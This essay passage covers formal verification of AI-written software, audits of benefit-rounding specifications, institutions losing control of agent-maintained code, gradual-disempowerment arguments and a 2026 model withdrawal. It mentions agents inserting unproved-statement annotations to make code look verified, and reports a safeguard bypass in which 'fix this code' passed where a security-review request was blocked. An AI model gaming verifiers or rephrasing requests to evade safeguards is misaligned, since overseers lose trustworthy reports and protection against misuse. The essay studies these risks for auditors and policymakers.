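It therefore doesn't matter who wrote the proof. If an AI system writes a proof with a gap, the checker rejects it, however convincing the gap would look to a human reader. In Lean, a language for writing proofs and programs, a small, closely studied program called the kernel does this checking. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, turns the code and the specification into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver, so its users have to trust more software. With either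 language, people have to trust the checker and understand the specification, but they don't have to read the code or the proof.

#### The benefit rule as a specification

Let w be the wage and x = 0.6w the unrounded benefit. The statute requires the payment b to be the whole number for which

b ≤ x + 0.5 < b + 1

For a wage of $613, x is 367.8 and x + 0.5 is 368.3, so b has to be 368. The program pays x with the cents removed, which mathematicians write as ⌊x⌋. To verify the program, the agency would need a proof that ⌊x⌋ meets the condition for every possible wage:

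⌊x⌋ ≤ x + 0.5 < ⌊x⌋ + 1

The left half is always true, but the right half is true only when the cents in x are below 50. It fails at $613, because 368.3 is not less than 368. No proof can exist, so the checker will never accept the program, however many attempts an agent makes. This result doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right wages to test or reading the right line. If the agency changes the program to pay ⌊x + 0.5⌋, the condition follows directly from the definition of ⌊ ⌋.

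But the agency may not have a specification. Its rules may have been lost everywhere except in the code, in which case the obvious step is to ask an agent to write the specification from the code. The agent finds that the program drops the cents and writes

b ≤ x < b + 1

The program meets this condition for every wage, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. But the proof shows that the program removes the cents from every claimant's benefit, which the statute forbids. An auditor who sees only the word "verified" would be worse off than before, because people are less likely to question a proof than a test result.

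A specification can also be correct but too weak. Suppose it requires only that the payment be a whole number of dollars less than a dollar from 60% of the wage. For a wage of $613, both $367 and $368 meet this requirement, so the faulty program and the correct one both pass.

Some proofs also cover less than they seem to because annotations let parts of the program go unproved. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), on how AI-written verified code fails, cites the Dafny manual on three of these annotations. One tells the verifier to accept a statement without proof, another turns off checking for part of the program, and a third marks code written outside Dafny. All three have legitimate uses, but an agent under pressure to produce a verified program could insert them wherever the proof is difficult. An auditor can find them with a text search, which is much easier than reading the code.

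#### What AI can verify now

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a Dafny program and its proof, receives the verifier's error messages and tries again. The system verified 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, a standard benchmark. That is 92.7%, 6.5 percentage points above the best earlier result in the paper's comparison. DafnyBench programs come with their code and specifications already written, so the model only has to supply the missing hints that the verifier needs. Breen and colleagues also tested the harder job of writing the code as well, using 250 competition problems that they translated into Dafny with a formal specification for each. Their system did substantially better on these than GPT-5.5 on its own.

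*Formal Disco* (2026) describes producing more than 100,000 complete verified programs, using Dafny and tools that verify C and Rust. None of these tools works on COBOL, so an agency would first have to translate its program or write a formal model of it.

Whole systems are still difficult to verify. *Vero* (2026) is a benchmark of 43 software projects, each with several connected parts, based on real repositories in areas such as cryptography and distributed systems. Agents receive specifications written in Lean and must produce either the proofs or both the code and the proofs. In August 2026 the leading agents fell short. A benefits system is more like these projects than like a competition problem, though its rounding rule alone would be easy to verify.

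*Vero* also provides good evidence that specifications need their own audit. People prepared its specifications by hand, and some still contained errors. The agents helped find them, because the benchmark let them prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. In the benefits agency, one part of a specification might require rounding to the nearest dollar while another, copied from the code, requires dropping the cents. No program can do both for a wage of $613, and an agent could prove it. The checker would confirm the proof, so the auditor wouldn't have to trust the agent. This method wouldn't catch a specification that is consistent but wrong, such as the one copied entirely from the code.

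Proofs don't make tests unnecessary either. Breen and colleagues found that verification and run-time tests measure different aspects of the code. The benefit program could meet its copied specification and still fail a test derived from the statute.

#### Who reads the specification?

*Formal Disco* proposes that people write or inspect the specification and leave the code to the verifier. This works very well for the rounding rule, whose specification is one line. A full benefits law runs to hundreds of pages with exceptions and cross-references, so its specification would also be long. Checking it would require both knowing what the law means and being able to read logic, and most lawyers and programmers can do only one of these.

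Examples can help a lawyer check the specification. A computer can work out what the specification requires for a selection of claimants and present the results as ordinary sentences. A lawyer who reads that a person with a wage of $613 receives $367 can object without knowing any logic. This tests the specification rather than the program, which is a better use of the lawyer's time because a mistake in the specification affects every program verified against it.

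### What verification leaves out

Rosenberg's 1980 objection that verification deals only with the program applies even to a proof against a correct specification. A muddled design process can produce a well-structured program, and proving things about the program does not clear up the muddle. She also worried about systems that cannot be understood in relation to the problem their users think they are solving.

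The benefits agency could have this problem even with a perfect proof. The proof covers the step from the average wage to the payment, but not how an employer reported the wage, which weeks went into the average, or what a clerk did when two employers reported different figures. If the wage is wrong, the payment will be wrong even if the program rounds it correctly. The agency could spend a great deal proving the part of the calculation that was least likely to go wrong.

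Her objection doesn't make verification useless. Proofs took a great deal of work in 1980, so it was reasonable to ask whether the effort would be better spent elsewhere. Now that AI agents can write many of them, an agency can verify its payment rules and still have money left to examine how its staff collect wage data. But making proofs easier to write doesn't increase how much of the system they can cover, and Rosenberg's argument about the rest still holds.

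It holds most clearly for the question of who is responsible for a payment. She quoted Weizenbaum's complaint that in such systems "responsibility has altogether evaporated", and asked who could be held responsible for programs that had evolved over so many years that they had no real authors. Some people at the time suggested that the computer should bear part of the responsibility, but she could not see what that would mean for the people affected by its decisions. The suggestion is no more useful when the author is an AI model, since a claimant who is owed $26 can't recover the money from a model.

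A benefits agency can make somebody answerable for code without requiring them to read it. A named official can approve the specification, including the sentence on rounding, and the agency can keep that approval with the program's versions and the data behind each decision. When a claimant appeals, the agency can then show which rule it applied and who approved it. Whether or not regulators require these records, they cost little to store at the time and may be impossible to reconstruct ten years later.

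Before an official could approve a specification for an old program, somebody would have to write one from the code and the statute. Wherever the two differ, the agency has to decide whether the difference is a mistake, a forgotten legal ruling or a concession that someone once had good reason to make. An AI agent can list the differences in an afternoon, but deciding what to do about them takes people who know what the government programme is for. In some cases nobody will remember the reason for a difference, so the agency will have to decide again what the rule should be and defend that decision as its own.

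## How an institution loses control of its software

An institution can stop understanding a program and still control it. Institutional control is an organisation's ability to know what its software does, change it when it decides to, and stop or replace it. A benefits agency whose staff cannot read Java still has control if it can get reliable answers about its payments, order a correction to how they are rounded, and move the work to another system. Its comprehension debt becomes a loss of control when it can no longer do these things, or can do them only for as long as a supplier allows.

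### From unread code to lost control

Suppose the bank with the late-fee program hands all its maintenance to coding agents. First, its staff stop reading the changes. Some teams have already stopped reading them. StrongDM forbids its engineers to review code, and one developer told Lyu and colleagues that people had started to give up on reviewing it.

Next, only the AI can repair the software. Some teams already act as if this were true, such as the one that gives its bugs to an agent because nobody understands the code. But people who don't repair their code by hand might still manage it given a few months, as programmers did with unfamiliar COBOL in the 1990s. The bank would be stuck only if it could no longer find anyone able to read the code. Stanford Law School warns that companies that work like StrongDM could reach this point, with nobody knowing why their software failed or how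 to fix it, because people had stopped reading code years earlier. This is still conjecture, since StrongDM's team started only in July 2025.

The bank may then start choosing policies to suit its software. Old benefit systems led Congress to settle for a flat $600 a week in 2020. Nobody seems to have documented a similar case with AI-maintained code, and agents could have the opposite effect by making complicated rules quick to program. But if an agent keeps failing the tests for a fee that depends on a customer's history, and nobody on the staff can tell whether the rule or the agent is at fault, the managers will probably settle for a flat fee.

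Finally, the system becomes too expensive to stop or replace. The IRS has been in this position with its taxpayer file for years. The evidence so far suggests that AI-written code will not become too expensive to replace. Orosz points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that many companies never replace old programs because a rewrite takes months or years. Agents translated most of Bun in 11 days. However, the bank would be replacing one agent-written program with another. It might find it much harder to stop using agents, because it would have to hire programmers and pay them to read code for months while its competitors kept releasing new features. No large institution appears to have tried to stop using agents, so the cost of doing so is also conjecture.

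*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar sequence for governments around 2049. Officials come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to contest those decisions, which makes the change permanent. COBOL's history gives some reason to doubt that permanence, since 22 states eventually moved their unemployment systems off the language. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes depending on AI, which need not disempower anyone, from permanently losing the means to challenge its decisions and revise how people use it. By that standard, a bank that can still hire people to read its code has a serious problem but has not lost control.

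### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system trying to take it from them. Economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more: these systems have always needed people to do the work. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has good reason to educate them, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse an order. A state that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them.

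If AI does the work instead, this implicit check weakens, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The shift to AI can happen without anyone planning it. A company that keeps close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may prefer software to officials because it costs less and never objects to instructions. Companies and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon, so human ability declines before AI can replace it.

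Kulveit and colleagues argue that government protection for people who lose their wages only shifts the burden. Citizens who live on state payments depend more on the state, while the state depends less on them because it no longer needs their taxes. In the worst case, people permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them and may struggle to meet even basic needs. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

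Kulveit and colleagues focus on economies, cultures and states, so their argument applies only indirectly to software maintenance. In the most relevant passage, on government offices, they argue that people can question a human official, but that an AI system's decisions may be too complex for meaningful human review, and that such review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". An agency that asks one model to check benefit code written by another already has a mild form of this problem.

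Programmers have also been a fairly small part of the implicit check. A programmer who is told to cut off payments to people with a legal right to them can ask questions, refuse or tell a newspaper, while an AI agent might simply write the code. But few programmers met the claimants, and institutions had removed much of their employees' discretion long before AI, as Bank of America did when it computerised its work. Replacing clerks with COBOL probably removed a bigger check than replacing COBOL programmers with agents will. Replacing the programmers still matters, because they may have been the last employees who knew how a rule affected people.

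### What the critics say

The economist Tyler Cowen responded in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) by asking when humans were ever in control. He expects many people to own AI systems, with plenty of checks and balances among them. He points out that any one person is already nearly powerless against the rest of society acting together, yet society hardly ever unites against someone. He sees no good argument that AI systems would collude against humans, especially if some were Chinese and others American.

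His point about collusion does not answer the paper's main argument, because Kulveit and colleagues describe harm that comes from ordinary competition. His question about control is harder to dismiss, and it applies well to old software. It would be difficult to name anyone who controlled Wisconsin's unemployment system after 50 years of patches.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that people will no longer earn wages but calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated", because people could still own capital and have AI systems invest it for them. On this view, the danger is much greater if the AI systems do not really serve their owners, or if a few people use them to take power. Kulveit answers that ownership can become a formality. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say over it. One critic replies that kings lost their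 power through civil wars and revolutions, which were hard for people not to notice.

The bank's position in part resembles the king's. It will always own the late-fee program and have the legal right to change it, but its control over the program depends on whether the agent does what the bank asks and whether anyone at the bank could tell if it didn't.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out conflict. In them, each loss of influence leads to another, and nobody puts up meaningful opposition. He borrows an image from the history of warfare, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. He expects some people to organise against AI and others in favour of it, so a trend towards disempowerment could split, reverse or end in a sudden break.

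Banks and governments face opposition of this kind from customers, courts and unions. But people have to notice a change before they can resist it, and few benefit claimants knew that their payments depended on COBOL. Jedlička also includes lock-in among the social forces he expects to matter, and the history of COBOL is a good example.

### Is Bun an example?

Soon after the Bun team merged its Rust translation, one commentator called the project a good toy model of gradual disempowerment. Bun's developers once knew their Zig code line by line. When they began delegating the writing to agents, they still knew the language and the assumptions behind the code. With the Rust version, even their supervision of the work is indirect, through tests and other agents. The commentator expected the consequences to spread, because so much other software depends on Bun, and suggested watching for code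 that grows at an unreasonable and compounding rate.

Others thought this was ordinary abstraction. Programmers had long pasted in code from websites without really reading it, and now they could change software on a scale that was impossible before. One person compared coding agents to farm machinery. People can no longer feed a modern country by hand, but they still decide what to grow, so the machinery makes society more fragile without taking power away from it. The best reply was that gradual disempowerment always looks like empowerment locally. Each team gets more done, but if it slowed down to study its own code, it would fall behind competitors that also use agents.

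Bun's owners still have most of the abilities that make up institutional control. They can change the program, and they release new versions often. If they wanted to replace it, agents could probably translate it again. They have less direct knowledge of the code than before, so their control has become more indirect, but so far they have not lost it. The proposed warning sign is hard to interpret. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and later about 780,000 lines of Rust, but the Rust count may include comments, and some of the increase may come from the change of language.

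Bun is also a poor test of dependence on a supplier, because the company that makes the model owns Bun. Most institutions will rent their models from another company.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, from using the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The consultancy Forrester explains in *Total Recall* that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans only if it had been able to tell which users were foreign.

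Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, which are meant to stop people from using the model for hacking. The company said the method was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws. Forrester reports that Fable's safeguards blocked a request to review code for security issues but allowed a request to "fix this code".

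Any institution that uses AI for maintenance makes requests like this all the time. A model that is good at repairing a bank's code is probably also good at finding weaknesses in other people's code. Governments may therefore be most likely to restrict the models that are most useful for maintenance.

The withdrawal seems to have done little damage. Forrester thought it was unlikely to affect companies substantially, because the models were so new that most companies had not built them into their products. Customers could also still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to a notice in a later model's instructions (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The models had been unavailable for 19 days.

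There were small signs of what a longer withdrawal might do. In Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*, Alberto Chierici describes building his wife an app that handles her health data. Fable 5 finished a feature that earlier models had consistently struggled with in about an hour and a half, just before the government cut off access. If he had started a week later, he might have had to wait until July. web-9ja's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Just Got Killed by Export Controls*, a blog post for developers, warned that automated work set up to use Fable by name would break for users outside the United States. Sumner, who had used Fable to translate Bun, was reluctant to say much about the project while the model was unavailable, but Claude Code moved to the Rust version of Bun during those weeks.

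Nobody appears to have reported that an organisation could not repair its own software. That is only mildly reassuring, because the withdrawal was short and customers could use other models. A government might one day withdraw a model during an emergency, after a bank has used it for years. Forrester warns that the supplier may be legally unable to give any notice.

### Could another model take over?

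Suppliers also routinely retire models. According to web-9ja, Anthropic phased out Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, 13 months after the dates in their technical names. The IRS's main taxpayer file is more than 60 years old. If models were replaced every 13 months, a program that lasted as long would go through about 55 of them. An institution with long-lived software therefore has to get used to changing models, whatever governments do.

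A model should usually be easier to replace than a person. An agent works mainly from the code, the tests and whatever notes it receives, and an agent from another company can read the same files. Results from Vals AI suggest that more than twenty models can translate the same COBOL projects. But these were small programs with clear tests, and nobody seems to have published an experiment in which one model takes over a large system that another has maintained for years.

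Forrester warns that models behave differently, so a company may have to redesign its processes before it can switch between them. It recommends testing a substitute in advance and listing every process that depends on a particular model. The list should include software from outside vendors, because a bank might use no AI itself and still depend on a supplier whose agents maintain the product. For its own late-fee program, the bank could occasionally give the same change to models from two companies and see whether the second model succeeds.

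An institution can also run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, where no supplier can switch it off. Forrester advises companies to explore this approach. Orosz (2026), in *Big implications of US banning Anthropic's new model, Fable*, noted that most of the capable open models come from China. That may make the best candidates politically awkward. Forrester thinks US companies that rush to Chinese or European suppliers would only exchange one dependence for another, and it is particularly worried about access by the Chinese state. Running a downloaded model locally should reduce that worry, since the institution's data need not leave its own machines. The institution would still need suitable hardware and people to operate it, and its copy would gradually fall behind newer models.

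Governments can try to create more suppliers. Three days after the withdrawal, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for France and Europe to build their own advanced models and the computing power to run them. That would give European banks more choice, but it will take time.

The owners of COBOL programs have long depended on a few specialists or on one contractor. Dependence on a rented model has different weaknesses.

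| | A few COBOL specialists | One contractor | A supplier's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the institution can lose it | People retire or change jobs | The contract ends or the company fails | The supplier retires it or a government blocks it |
| Likely warning | Often years | Often months | Anything from months to none |
| Who else is affected | Few others | The contractor's other clients | All the model's customers |
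| What the institution may lose with it | Unwritten reasons for the rules | The same, unless the contractor wrote them down | Instructions and notes that nobody saved |
| Replacement | Retired staff or slow training | Another contractor, who has to learn the system | Another model, perhaps within hours for simple work |

A single bank is probably better off losing a model than losing its last COBOL expert. For the financial system as a whole, the model is riskier, because many banks could lose it at the same time. UK Finance, which represents British banks, says more generally that a shared technology supplier could disrupt several firms at once if it shut down a service as a precaution.

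### Who answers for code that nobody reviewed

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a login system, no person sees it, and an intruder gets in as a result. The customer might blame the engineers who set up the agents, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. Stanford Law School argues that existing law does not make clear which of them is liable. Product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties developed on the assumption that a person had looked at the work.

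The seller would also have trouble explaining to a buyer how it made the product. It could truthfully say that agents wrote the code, that other agents tested it against imitations of the buyer's services, and that the scores were above its threshold. But no industry standard defines a good enough score, and purchasing checklists don't cover whether the agents that wrote the software have the same blind spots as the agents that tested it.

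The seller's contract probably contains the same "as is" terms and liability limits that software companies have used for decades. Those terms once covered mistakes by programmers who had at least read the code. Stanford Law School suggests that a confident seller could instead offer a warranty based on its test scores and the range of situations it tested. As of February 2026, nobody had done so. Insurers had no category for such software, and investors would have seen the warranty as an unnecessary risk.

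These gaps mostly concern the companies that make software. The bank still has to answer to its customers for the late fee it charged, whoever wrote the code, but it may not be able to recover its losses from the supplier.

British rules make named senior managers personally accountable for parts of a financial firm's business. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), two British regulators reported in June 2025 that firms were worried about who would be responsible when an outside supplier's AI tool made automated decisions about customers, and that some had held back from using such tools as a result. This is a small example of the resistance that Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios leave out. This resistance depends on managers knowing what they are responsible for, so it may be weaker when an agent quietly changes a program that a bank has used for years.

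### What British regulators asked for

Britain's financial regulators have chosen not to write special rules for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says they consider their existing rules sufficient, including those on senior managers, model risk, recovery from disruption and outsourcing. Instead, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has promised examples of good and poor practice. The bank therefore has to work out for itself how the existing rules apply to an agent that rewrites its fee program. Gradient Institute argues that institutions designed their purchasing, checking and accountability for a time when software took much longer to write. It refers institutions to existing guidance, such as the secure software development framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

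Regulators have paid more attention to dependence on suppliers. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) says meetings with firms in late 2025 led to a recommendation for minimum standards for AI suppliers. The Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that a group of experts and firms was studying the risk of relying on a few outside model providers. Britain also has legal powers to supervise "critical third parties", the suppliers its financial system depends on. In April 2026 the committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to use these powers on major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

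On 15 May 2026, four weeks before the withdrawal of Fable, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury published a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber security, which Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises. It mainly concerns attackers who use AI. In the FCA's version, the authorities tell firms to be ready to fix large numbers of vulnerabilities and to recover quickly from disruption. They also suggest that firms consider automated defences that can work as fast as an AI-driven attack. The advice is sensible, but it gives banks another reason to let agents change code faster than people can read it. Kulveit and colleagues expected such pressure to come from competitors, but here it also comes from attackers and regulators.

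UK Finance reports that the Bank of England is also considering exercises in which many firms are disrupted at once. The Bank could use one to find out what would happen if a widely used model disappeared overnight.

The published descriptions of these measures cover responsibility, suppliers and recovery, but contain little about whether a firm's staff need to understand its code. The closest topic is the expert group's work on explainability in generative AI. But even if researchers could fully explain how a model produces its output, the bank's staff might not understand the fee program that the model wrote. The bank could also do very well in a recovery exercise by switching to a second model within an hour. That would show that it can replace its supplier, but it could still employ nobody who knows why accounts less than 32 days old pay no late fee.
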